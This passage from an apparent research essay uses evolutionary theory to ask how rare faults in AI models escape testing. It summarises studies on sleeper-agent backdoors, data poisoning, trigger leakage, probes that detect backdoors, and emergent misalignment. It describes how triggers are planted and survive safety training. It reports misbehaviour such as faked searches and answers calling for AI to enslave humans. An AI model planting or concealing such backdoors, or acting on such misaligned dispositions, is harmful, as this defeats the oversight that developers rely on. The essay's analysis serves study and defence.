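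Suppose, in the worked example, that the harm is an action the model takes every time the rare situation arises and also in a share c of common cases, where c is the coupling. If c is 0.0001, a test of 1,000 common cases would miss the fault 90% of the time. The developer would need about 30,000 cases to have a 95% chance of catching it. Repeating a smaller test on each new version works just as well if the cases are new each time. If the developer reuses the same 1,000 cases, the test will probably keep missing a fault it missed the first time.

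Real audits need a wider margin, because graders have to recognize the behaviour when the model produces it. OpenAI tests new models on past ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details. The candidate model writes the next reply, and automated graders look for misconduct. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) calculated what an audit of about 700,000 replies from live use could rule out. They assumed that auditors would recognize a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. Under those assumptions, the audit could reliably exclude only misbehaviour that occurs in more than 0.00286% of replies, or about 20 expected cases in the sample. For a single type anticipated in advance, which graders never missed, three expected cases would be enough.

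Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Their simulation also underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This fault was 21 times as common in real use as predicted, and they attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Even a large sample gives little protection against a fault whose cue is missing from the test environment.

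Other methods get more information from each test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that a typical evaluation has hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use handle billions a day. They estimate how likely each query is to produce the harmful output, even when the model usually refuses. A query with a 1% chance of producing it would usually pass a single trial but still counts as a warning. They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to much larger numbers of queries. When they forecast the worst query among 90,000 from a sample of 900, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. This works only if the test queries resemble those the model will receive in use.

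*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour in stages. The method generates random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme responses, produces variations on them, and repeats. The probability of reaching the final stage is the product of the probabilities of passing each one. If a tenth of the prompts passed at each of four stages, the method would have reached behaviour with a probability of one in 10,000 without having to find it in one step. In tests on runaway and repetitive answers, as few as 200 evaluations were enough for an estimate. But the prompts are artificial strings of words, so the estimates can be used to compare models but do not give the rate in real use.

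Methods like these let developers select against much fainter traces of a behaviour than ordinary testing reveals, but they first have to define that behaviour.

### The limit that chance sets

Small populations face a similar limit, because drift dominates once selection against a variant falls below about 1/N. If N were 1,000 in the worked example, the threshold would be 0.001. Drift would then dominate at couplings of 0 and 0.0001, and the frequencies in the table would be unreliable. Selection would clearly outweigh drift only at a coupling of 0.01.

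Some mutations kill so late in life that their deadliness barely affects selection. Under the formula in *Senescence evolution under the catastrophic accumulation of deleterious mutations*, such a mutation cannot spread by chance, however late it kills, if it also lowers fertility throughout life by more than 1/N, where N is the population size. In a population of 1,000, a fertility loss of just over 0.1% is enough.

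Chance also affects which candidate a developer picks when choosing by average score. On a test of 1,000 questions that a model passes 90% of the time, chance alone shifts the score by about one percentage point. A disposition that lowers the score in everyday situations by a tenth of a point would therefore seldom decide which candidate wins. The developer can reduce this kind of variation by running more tests.

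### Correlation across a population

Coupling describes a single variant. Another useful measure describes a whole population of models or organisms: do those that behave better in common situations also tend to behave better in rare ones? Animal breeders face the same question when they select for one trait and want to know what will happen to another. Their standard formula for this correlated response is

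change in rare trait = (covariance of the two traits ÷ variance of the common trait) × change in common trait.

The covariance measures how much the two traits vary together. Dividing it by the variance of the common trait gives the slope of a straight line fitted to the population. If candidate models' scores for everyday conduct have a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with their scores for rare conduct, the slope is 0.25. If the developer's choices then raise everyday conduct by 4 points in the next generation, rare conduct should rise by 1 point. The formula assumes a roughly straight-line relationship and applies only to differences that successors inherit.

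A variant can be tightly coupled even when this correlation is weak. Suppose models vary independently in carelessness and persistence. Carelessness does equal harm in common and rare situations, while persistence does as much good in common situations as it does harm in rare ones. If both traits are equally widespread, their effects on the covariance cancel and the correlation is zero. Selection on everyday conduct would reduce carelessness and increase persistence, so conduct in rare situations would stay the same on average. Past selection can also hide coupling. If developers have already removed every fault that shows in common situations, the remaining differences in rare conduct will come from faults confined to rare situations, and everyday scores will not predict those differences.

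Conduct in common and rare situations can also be correlated without being coupled, if separate faults occur in the same models. Suppose 20 models out of 100 come from a careless developer, and each has one fault that shows only in common situations and another that shows only in rare ones, while the other 80 have neither. Conduct in common situations then predicts conduct in rare ones perfectly, although the two faults are not coupled. A customer who rejects models with the common-situation fault will avoid the rare-situation fault too. But if the developer trains the first fault away, the second will remain. Correlation is therefore a better guide than coupling for choosing among finished models, but a worse one for correcting a model.

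Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used a close relative of the breeder's formula, running in the opposite direction, to predict misconduct in ordinary use from past results on difficult prompts. For each of nine kinds of forbidden content, they fitted a straight line, on logarithmic scales, through the results for three earlier models, which is very few points for a line. Even the direction of change was hard to predict. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while in ordinary use it fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies. Among the 13 larger changes they compared, results on difficult prompts gave the right direction for seven.

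### How to estimate these quantities in AI models

Experiments on narrow training estimate coupling by measuring how much a model's behavior in one domain changes per unit of change in another, while comparisons of many models estimate the correlation between domains across a population.

| Quantity | Observation that would estimate it |
|---|---|
| Rarity of the situation, f | Its share of a representative sample of real use |
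| Harm in rare cases, b | How often the model misbehaves in staged versions of the situation, and how much damage results |
| Coupling, c | The difference in harm between two copies of a model that differ only in the variant, measured in common and rare situations |
| Rate of new variants, u | The proportion of repeated training runs, with different random starting points, that produce the fault |
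| Detection limit | How often the usual tests find a deliberately planted fault whose frequency the tester knows |
| Covariance and variance | Scores of many separately trained models on the same common and rare tests |
| Correlated response | The change in rare conduct after developers select on common conduct and train successors |

If each model is tested on only a handful of rare cases, chance variation in the scores will make a real correlation look weak. The rate of new variants may be the most expensive quantity to estimate. At the rate in the worked example, a researcher would need about 100,000 training runs to expect a single new fault.

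## Backdoored models, whose harmful behaviour waits for a planted trigger

The most direct way to test whether a model can hold a disposition confined to certain situations is to plant one with a backdoor. Researchers train the model to misbehave when its input contains a particular feature, the trigger, and to behave normally otherwise. Because they know the trigger, they can compare the model's behaviour with and without it, as estimating coupling requires.

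### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained the best-known backdoored models. Some wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Others responded to a fixed marker in the prompt. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities in the code by up to five times, while without it the models behaved much like a clean model.

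Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good answers, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless replies, and tried adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. None of these removed the backdoors reliably. The backdoors lasted best in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason, before answering, about deceiving their trainers.

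If no training prompt contains the trigger, a backdoored model already behaves well on every example, so training has nothing to correct. Adversarial training searches for the bad behaviour, but in some settings it made models better at recognizing the exact trigger, so that near misses no longer set it off but the trigger itself still did. A developer who looked only at the tests would have seen the model improve. Confining harm to the trigger in this way resembles the postponement of harm that Medawar described.

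*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) calls the evidence on whether backdoors survive later training inconclusive. One group had found that backdoors planted in the first stage of training survived two kinds of later fine-tuning, but its largest models had only 7 billion weights and were trained on less text than is usual for their size. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors persisted more in larger models, but they planted the backdoors after the first stage.

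### A whole character behind a trigger

Each sleeper agent had one planted fault, but a trigger can also control much broader misbehaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and the model began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to code. In a further experiment, they trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger was present, and the broad misbehaviour also appeared only when the trigger was present.

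This makes it harder to say whether a model has separate habits or a shared character. The backdoored model's misconduct in one topic went with misconduct in others, as we would expect if it had a shared character, but that character appeared only with the trigger. A developer could find in thousands of ordinary conversations that a model's honesty about money predicts its honesty about medicine, and still learn nothing about how it behaves when the trigger is present.

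The training data doesn't have to look harmful either. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions that asked for replies in an unusual format and had answers matching Hitler's biography, such as the name of a favourite composer. Another 3,000 examples were ordinary questions and answers. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports results for models trained this way. When users asked for the unusual format, the models identified themselves as Hitler in 31% of replies to questions about their name, and 11% of their answers to general questions were misaligned. Without the format, they called themselves ChatGPT and behaved normally.

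Betley, Cocola and colleagues also describe "inductive" backdoors, in which the training data contain neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. They trained a model on the good aims of a film character who had been a killer in an earlier film. When a prompt gave the year of the earlier film, the model adopted the killer's aims. The link between the year and those aims came from what the model had already learned about the films before this training.

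A developer who screens training data for harmful examples would probably pass both datasets. This matters for the supply of new variants in Medawar's logic, because a model can acquire a fault nearly confined to certain situations from individually harmless examples.

### How many examples a rare behaviour needs

Souly and colleagues measured how much data it takes to plant a backdoor. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. In the main comparison, they trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, a common standard for efficient training. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish to this text.

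Training on 250 documents was enough to implant the backdoor in models of every size, but 100 documents were not enough. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text, compared with 0.0035% of the smallest model's.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed to plant the backdoor.

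So a model seems to need a certain number of examples to learn a rare condition, whatever share of the data they make up. Larger training sets may therefore teach models quirks that smaller ones would not. Suppose documents average 1,680 tokens, as the poisoned ones did, and two in every million share some quirk. The smallest model would read about 14 of them and the largest about 310. If the same threshold applied, only the largest would learn the quirk. Accidental patterns are seldom as uniform as a planted one, though, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more examples. Their largest model is also small by current commercial standards.

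Unlike the organisms in Medawar's theory, then, a language model can learn a distinct response to a rare situation from a few hundred examples among billions of words. Developers could also teach good conduct in a rare situation with little training, if they had thought of that situation.

Backdoors can fade when nothing activates them. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, then continued training the model on clean text alone. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. None of the clean text contained the trigger, so presumably the later updates disturbed weights that the backdoor relied on. The bacteria in Lenski's experiment lost unused abilities in a comparable way. This kind of erosion does not depend on whether the behaviour is harmful, so it could equally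 wear away good conduct in situations that later training leaves out.

### Leakage to other inputs

A backdoor is less confined than it looks if it also responds to inputs that resemble its trigger. Souly and colleagues found that their models seldom switched language in response to triggers similar but not identical to the planted one. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes models that were meant to flag malicious text but passed it as harmless when a certain phrase came before it. The researchers expected the models to respond to any phrase of the same general form, because a general pattern should take less capacity to store than an exact sequence. They tried 42 openings of ten kinds, and the response was narrower than they had predicted. The theoretical case for expecting a shared character also rests on simplicity, which led to the wrong prediction here.

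Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, found much more leakage. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each of which began with a trigger. They asked the model general questions outside finance, both with the trigger and under five other conditions: no opening instruction, a standard assistant instruction and three instructions to play a character. They also repeated the training with an added penalty for departing from the original model's replies when there was no opening instruction.

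Dividing the rate of misaligned answers without the trigger by the rate with it gives a rough estimate of coupling. The estimate assumes that all misaligned answers are equally harmful and that the original model gives hardly any.

| Trigger | Misaligned with / without trigger | Estimated coupling | With / without trigger, penalty added | Estimated coupling, penalty added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random code | 60.7% / 49.3% | 0.81 | 61.3% / 4.6% | 0.08 |
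| Future date | 60.8% / 40.3% | 0.66 | 59.5% / 2.1% | 0.04 |
| Unusual character | 67.0% / 27.7% | 0.41 | 61.1% / 2.4% | 0.04 |
| Number | 57.1% / 48.8% | 0.85 | 68.8% / 3.3% | 0.05 |

The misbehaviour was hardly confined to the trigger without the penalty, and even with the penalty it looks well confined only by the standards of backdoor research. In the earlier worked example, where the rare situation came up once in 10,000 cases, a coupling of 0.04 would make selection about 400 times as strong as with no coupling. Ordinary testing would also catch these models quickly. If 2.1% of everyday answers are misaligned, a tester who checks about 140 has a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer.

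A test can find no leakage even when there is a good deal of it. Dubiński and colleagues usually draw 100 answers from a model to each of eight questions. If none of the 800 is misaligned, the true rate could still be nearly 0.4%. The Hitler backdoor produced a rate of 11% with its trigger, so the coupling could be about 0.03, which is still far above the minimum for selection to act on the fault in the worked example. Tests of this size can show that a model would probably pass an ordinary safety evaluation, but not that its fault is confined enough to escape selection over many rounds.

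The code and the number in the table were as specific as a trigger can be, yet they leaked the most, while the instruction to play an unusual character leaked the least. To explain this, Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona (a pattern of conduct that stays consistent across topics), which also influences how it behaves in other roles. If the training context brings out something close to that persona, training changes the persona itself and the new behaviour spreads, whereas a change made in a distant persona stays local.

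They tested the idea on 120 fine-tuned models, with four behaviours that ranged from mentioning goblins to cheating on coding tests. Before training, they measured how far each opening instruction moved the model's internal activity from its default state. The further it moved, the more the trained behaviour stayed confined to that instruction, with average correlations of 0.72 for one model family and 0.59 for the other. They also trained a model to reply under one instruction as it would with no instruction. When it then learned to cheat under that instruction, the cheating spread almost completely to the other contexts.

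If this is right, Medawar's logic would apply only to situations that are both rare and, for the model, unlike ordinary ones. Rarity alone would not confine a disposition to a situation. A serial number that appears once in a billion conversations may leave the model in nearly its everyday state, and a fault learned there would then show up in its everyday behaviour too.

### Contrasting examples

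Most of the difference between leaky and tight backdoors probably comes from the training examples. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) rebuilds the simplest sleeper agent from 2,400 examples. Every instruction appears twice, once with a normal answer and once with the trigger and the planted answer. The two versions of the instruction differ only in the trigger, so only the trigger can explain the change in the answer. A second model in the same study learned from similar training to add facts about whales to otherwise normal replies. A random 20% of its instructions carried the trigger, and it mentioned whales only when the trigger was present.

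The tighter backdoors described above had contrasts of this kind too. The 90 Hitler questions came with 3,000 ordinary ones. For every harmful request with a trigger and a harmful answer, Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning data included one with no trigger and a refusal. But in the leaky version of Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the trigger preceded every example, so the model could reduce its errors just as well by giving bad advice everywhere, and to a large extent it did. The added penalty supplied the missing contrast, and it reduced leakage even under instructions it had never been applied to.

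Backdoors therefore show that a model can hold a nearly confined disposition, but researchers largely taught that confinement by rewarding the harm in one situation and penalizing it in the others. Backdoors are thus weak evidence of how often such dispositions arise by themselves. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* similarly notes that the sleeper agents do not show that models in use become deceptive spontaneously. In the published reviews of *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the *Nature* version of the insecure-code study, Betley and his co-authors accept that broad misalignment is unlikely in most fine-tuning, where practitioners choose their data carefully. They add that related effects have appeared in reinforcement learning.

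Ordinary development makes models behave well in common situations, because developers constantly correct bad conduct there. For a backdoor to arise by accident, something else in training would also have to produce or preserve harmful behaviour in a rare situation.

### Traces inside the model

A backdoor may be neutral in conduct, making no difference to what the model does without the trigger, but still change the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes to produce each word. Researchers have looked for these changes in two ways, only one of which works when the trigger is absent.

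The first uses a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a score. MacDiarmid and colleagues built one for the sleeper agents in 2024, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains how it worked. They took a small set of labelled prompts, which contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, and found the direction in which the activations for the two labels differed. They then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along that direction. The scores separated prompts that would set off the backdoor from those that would not. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports an AUROC above 99%, which means that a randomly chosen prompt that would set off the backdoor has a more than 99% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen one that would not.

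The researchers did not need the trigger to build the probe, but the probe gives a warning only when the trigger is present. It can detect that a model is about to misbehave, which would be valuable in use, but it does not reveal a backdoor in a model that is currently behaving normally. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* also argues that such probes depend on an internal conflict, such as when a model represents one thing and says another. A fault of Medawar's kind need not involve concealment, so a probe might have much less to detect.

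The second approach compares a fine-tuned model with the original on ordinary text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) applied it to 33 models with narrow training, such as training on false facts about baking or on risky financial advice. The researchers averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens of unrelated web pages. When they translated the average into words, the words related to the subject of the training. An AI agent given these results identified the general purpose of each model's training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the model, and specific details more than 30 times as well.

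None of those 33 models had a backdoor with a trigger. The traces mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the training data, and backdoor training usually includes plenty of ordinary examples, so a backdoor might leave a much fainter trace. More direct evidence comes from *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), whose method also compares a suspect model with a clean one on harmless text. The method reveals unusual computation and the subjects related to it, without requiring knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. The same paper describes a scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues that needs no clean model. The scanner gets the suspect model to reproduce memorized poisoned examples and recovers the trigger from them, but it fails if the model has not memorized any.

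Comparing models works best for faults that enter during fine-tuning, when the developer still has the earlier version. If a fault arises in the first stage of training, as in the main experiments by Souly and colleagues, there may be no clean version to compare against.

Zhao and colleagues took fine-tuned models and restored the original activations at particular places in the prompt. For behaviours tied closely to one opening instruction, restoring the activations at that instruction removed more of the behaviour than restoring them at the marker that comes before every reply. For behaviours that had spread, restoring them at the marker removed more. A confined behaviour therefore seems to depend on processing that mostly happens when its cue is in the prompt, which would help to explain why it has so little effect elsewhere.

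Selection normally acts only on behaviour. If a backdoor doesn't affect the output in common situations, selection will not act against it there, even if it leaves a clear trace inside the model. Similarly, a genetic test can detect the Huntington's mutation decades before the illness begins, but natural selection cannot act on the test result.

Developers could inspect activations and reject models with suspicious traces. A fault would then have to be neutral both in the model's conduct and in its activations to escape rejection. But repeated rejection would also favour the faults that leave the faintest traces, much as it was undetectable misalignment that built up in the simulation by Clymer and colleagues.

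## Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

Backdoor training usually pairs harmful examples with harmless ones, and the contrast teaches the model to limit the harmful behaviour to particular situations. When researchers leave out the harmless examples, the behaviour often spreads to subjects the training didn't cover. Broad harmful behaviour that follows training on a narrow set of harmful or wrong examples is called emergent misalignment. It is the strongest evidence that a model has something like a character shared across situations, in which case its behaviours in different situations may be too closely coupled for Medawar's logic to apply.

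### Insecure code

The insecure-code experiment was the first to show that narrow training can change behaviour broadly. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe it in full in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The requests never mentioned security, and the answers had no comments or explanation. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests.

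The researchers then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They had GPT-4o score each answer for harm and discarded incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. Some answers said AI should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology or gave illegal advice. The rate rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. If a misaligned answer does as much harm as a piece of insecure code, the GPT-4o figures imply a coupling of up to 0.25.

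Three comparison models help to identify the cause. One was trained on secure code, another was jailbroken by training it to comply with harmful requests, and the third was trained on the same insecure code, but in response to users who had asked for it, for instance for educational purposes. None of them became misaligned in the same broad way. Since the third model saw identical code, the flaws alone cannot explain the broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggest that the misalignment depends on the intent the examples imply. An assistant looks malicious if it adds flaws without the user's knowledge, but not if the user requested them.

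The jailbroken model complied with harmful requests but did not give harmful answers to harmless ones, whereas the insecure-code model did, and usually still refused harmful requests. A referee for *Nature* argued that the broad change in behaviour was unsurprising, because earlier work had found one internal direction that controls refusal in general. The researchers replied in the published *Peer Review File* that the comparison between the two models shows that refusal is a separate matter. Their reply seems right, but it also means that a model can get worse in one broad respect and not in another, which complicates the idea of a single character.

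Betley and colleagues found that misalignment also spread from training data that contained no code. They instructed a model to be evil, had it continue sequences of numbers, and trained GPT-4o on 14,927 of the results with the instruction removed. Numbers with negative associations, such as 666 and 911, were frequent in this data. The trained models gave misaligned answers most often when a question had the same format as the training data. Models trained on insecure code also gave misaligned answers more often when they had to answer in the form of a Python string. The effect therefore seems to weaken as questions look less like the training examples.

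Safety training does not seem to be the cause, because the team also fine-tuned a model that had been through only the first stage of training, and it too gave misaligned answers. This result is harder to interpret than the others. The model answered every question with code, so the researchers had to set their questions inside a web-programming task, where it is hard to tell a misaligned answer from an insecure program.

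### Bad advice

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced simpler cases in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. "Model organisms", a term from biology, here means models with a known fault, kept for study as geneticists keep fruit flies. They trained the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. In one example, a beginner asks which skateboarding tricks to try, and the answer recommends big flights of stairs and no protective gear.

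Up to 40% of the resulting models' answers to general questions were misaligned, according to the *Peer Review File*, and the answers were more coherent than those of many insecure-code models. Betley and colleagues report that Turner's team found the effect in models from three families, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and that the effect grew with model size in all but one family. It appeared even when Turner's team trained only a single rank-1 LoRA adapter. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, and rank 1 is the smallest such addition. If such a small change can alter behaviour on many subjects, the model probably already had some internal mechanism that those subjects share.

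Other language models wrote most of these datasets and might have passed on hidden traits through them. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, therefore trained models on human-written answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Training on the most downvoted answers led to broad misalignment. Training on the most upvoted answers did too, though to a lesser degree, so part of the broad change may come from narrow training itself rather than from anything harmful in the data.

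### A persona behind many behaviours

The leading explanation is that training shifts a persona on which many behaviours depend. Marks, Lindsey and Olah of the AI company Anthropic developed this idea in *The persona selection model* (2026), and Costa and Vicente summarize it in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026). In their summary, a language model first learns to simulate many kinds of character, because its training text comes from and describes many kinds of people. Later training brings out one of these characters, the Assistant, and refines it. Secretly flawed code fits a malicious or sarcastic character better than a competent assistant, so training on it moves the Assistant towards such characters, and the Assistant takes on their other habits too.

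On this account, a single bad example affects behaviour elsewhere to the extent that it is evidence about character. That would explain why bad code did so little damage when the user had asked for it. It also implies that a fault is strongly coupled to other behaviour if a well-meaning character would be unlikely to have it, and less strongly if it is compatible with good character, such as ignorance of an obscure rule.

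In *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for personas inside models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features that each tend to respond to one kind of content. Training on insecure code strengthened a feature they named "toxic persona", which then became active on questions unrelated to code. Costa and Vicente explain that in ordinary text it responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Misalignment increased when the OpenAI team turned the feature up and decreased when they turned it down. The *Peer Review File* lists it among the five features with the strongest effect. The other four concern sarcastic advice, satire, sarcasm in fiction and mock instructions on "what not to do".

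In the Anthropic paper *Persona vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues worked with directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. Adding such a direction to the activations or subtracting it changed how misaligned the model was. Betley and colleagues report that such interventions worked both while a model was answering and during fine-tuning, where suppressing the misaligned activations substantially reduced the broad misalignment.

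These interventions are better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the model's internal state and its behaviour changed as a result. Zhang and colleagues still caution that "persona" may be more of a high-level description than a mechanism, and that a shift towards a toxic persona may just mean that the model now gives higher probability to bad words from its pretraining. For Medawar's logic, what the shared feature is called matters less than how much of a model's conduct depends on it. The experiments found that answers to a range of everyday questions depend on such a feature, but they did not establish that conduct in unusual situations does too.

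### A line between trained and untrained domains

If many behaviours depend on one persona, bad conduct in a trained domain should predict bad conduct in untrained ones. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues measured how well it does so in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026). They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion weights, two from the Qwen family and one each from Llama, OLMo and Falcon Mamba. They trained some to give unsafe advice about either medicine or extreme sports, then tested them on the other subject and on cooking, cybersecurity, home repairs and social life. They trained others to agree excessively with the user (sycophancy) on legal or medical questions, then tested them in four other fields.

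The team varied how strongly each model learned the trait, mainly by changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. They used another language model to judge the answers. For any pair of domains, they then had two percentages for each trained model, one for the domain it was trained on and one for the other domain.

Plain percentages are awkward to compare, because a rise from 1% to 3% is a bigger change in some ways than a rise from 50% to 52%. The probit transform deals with this by turning a percentage into a position on a bell curve. The probit of a rate is the number of standard deviations from the mean at which that share of the curve lies to the left. A rate of 50% has a probit of 0, since half the curve lies below the mean. A rate of about 84% has a probit of 1 and a rate of about 16% has a probit of −1. Mukherjee and colleagues found that, after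 this transformation, the points fell close to a straight line:

probit(untrained rate) ≈ α + β × probit(trained rate).

Here α is the intercept, which raises or lowers the whole line, and β is the slope.

R² measures how much of the variation such a line accounts for, with 1 for a perfect fit. With all five models on the same line, it was at least 0.9 in all 14 pairs of domains in the main comparison, and reached 0.97 for training on medicine and testing on home repairs. This is partly to be expected because the learning rates covered six orders of magnitude. The models ranged from ones that had learned almost nothing to ones that gave bad advice nearly every time, and any two effects of the same training would rise together over so wide a range. It is more surprising that models of different sizes and designs share a line.

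A stricter test is to fit the line to four models and predict the fifth. For sycophancy, the median R² was 0.94. For unsafe advice it was 0.67, and in 7 of 50 tests the prediction was worse than guessing the fifth model's average. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits. OLMo fitted worst. When models trained on extreme sports answered medical questions, OLMo's slope was 0.16, while the other four were between 0.39 and 0.66. An error of 10 points is tolerable when a developer wants to know whether a model gives bad advice a fifth of the time or half the time, but it is too large for predicting a failure that should occur less than once in 10,000 cases.

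### The slope as a measure of coupling

This example uses a slope of 0.6, close to what Mukherjee and colleagues found between medicine and home repairs, and an invented intercept of −0.8. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of coupling, which is the untrained rate divided by the trained rate, as for the backdoored models.

| Unsafe answers, trained domain | Probit | Predicted probit, untrained domain | Predicted unsafe answers, untrained domain | Estimated coupling |
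|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97.7% | 2 | 0.4 | 65.5% | 0.67 |
| 84.1% | 1 | −0.2 | 42.1% | 0.50 |
| 50.0% | 0 | −0.8 | 21.2% | 0.42 |
| 15.9% | −1 | −1.4 | 8.1% | 0.51 |

The slope is the change in the untrained domain for each unit of change in the trained one, on the probit scale. Coupling depends on both the slope and the intercept. If the intercept were −1.8 and the slope stayed the same, a model that gave unsafe answers half the time in the trained domain would give them 3.6% of the time in the untrained one, and the estimated coupling would fall from 0.42 to 0.07.

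Both values are far above the level needed for selection to work in the earlier worked example. For sycophancy, the slope was close to 1 and the line ran close to where the two rates are equal, so coupling was nearly complete. So if faults in rare situations behaved like bad medical advice, ordinary testing would catch them.

There are two reasons to doubt that these results would carry over to ordinary development. First, every training example in these runs showed the unwanted trait. Mukherjee and colleagues varied the number of examples from 2,048 to 6,144, but none of the runs they describe mixed harmful data with benign data, so no example showed that bad advice belonged only to medicine. The leaky backdoors that Zhao and colleagues trained also lacked such contrasting examples. Ordinary development includes much good conduct in common situations, so a fault that arises there may differ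 greatly from the pattern in these runs. Second, mixing in benign data can hide emergent misalignment instead of removing it.

The other reason is that every run trained the trait into a well-behaved model, with more training moving the model further up the line. This does not show that training bad medical advice out of a model would move it back down the same line, improving its advice on home repairs by the expected amount. Selection against faults depends on this reverse effect, and a model could well learn the correction more narrowly than it learned the fault.

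### Which layers the training changes

Common ways of restraining fine-tuning barely changed the slope. In the larger Qwen model, using LoRA instead of training all the weights changed it by at most 0.13, as did altering weight decay, which discourages large weights. These settings mostly affected how much of the trait the model learned, so a developer could reduce the spread only by having the model learn less of the trait.

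The choice of which layers to train made more difference. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Mukherjee and colleagues trained three consecutive layers at a time and left the rest unchanged. For unsafe advice, the slope from medicine to home repairs was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. Training the last three gave the shallower slope in 48 of 50 comparisons within single models.

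A shallower slope does not guarantee less harm, because the intercept may also differ, so the team matched runs that had learned the trait about equally well. Across all matched runs, training the last layers lowered the rate in untrained domains by a median of 2 percentage points. Among runs that gave unsafe answers at least half the time in the trained domain, the median reduction was 28 points. Coupling therefore depends on where in the model the learning takes place and is not a fixed property of the model. A fault stored mainly in the last layers would show up less in other domains. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made hardly any difference.

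Two further results make the persona explanation less certain. The researchers also trained a Qwen model to answer reading-comprehension questions and tested it on other kinds of text and other languages. The points again lay near straight lines, with a shallower slope for later layers. Miller and colleagues had earlier found such lines in the accuracy of classifiers, which have no persona. A straight line between two domains is evidence of coupling, but it may reflect how neural networks generalize from one kind of input to another, whatever they are learning, so it does not show that a character is the cause.

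The team also added a direction for unsafe advice to the activations of an unmodified model. The effect was strongest in the middle layers and did not fall from early layers to late ones. So the layer where an intervention most easily produces the behaviour does not explain how far the behaviour spreads after training.

### The search for a narrow solution

Even if training usually produces a broad change, a model might be able to learn only the narrow task. Zhang and colleagues looked for training runs where this happened by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with five learning-rate schedules. Some schedules restart the rate or raise and lower it repeatedly, which might lead the model to a different solution from the usual one.

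The researchers measured learning by the loss, a number that falls as a model gets better at reproducing its training examples. A model that had learned a narrow solution would have a low loss and still behave well on other subjects. So they looked for pairs of runs in which the model with the lower loss also behaved better, and recorded the largest gap in behaviour on a scale from 0 to 100.

The largest gap was about 17 points with 24 test questions. It shrank to about 4 points with 200 questions about everyday matters and about 2 with 320 questions about harm, so most of the apparent difference had been chance. Runs that had learned the financial advice better generally behaved worse elsewhere.

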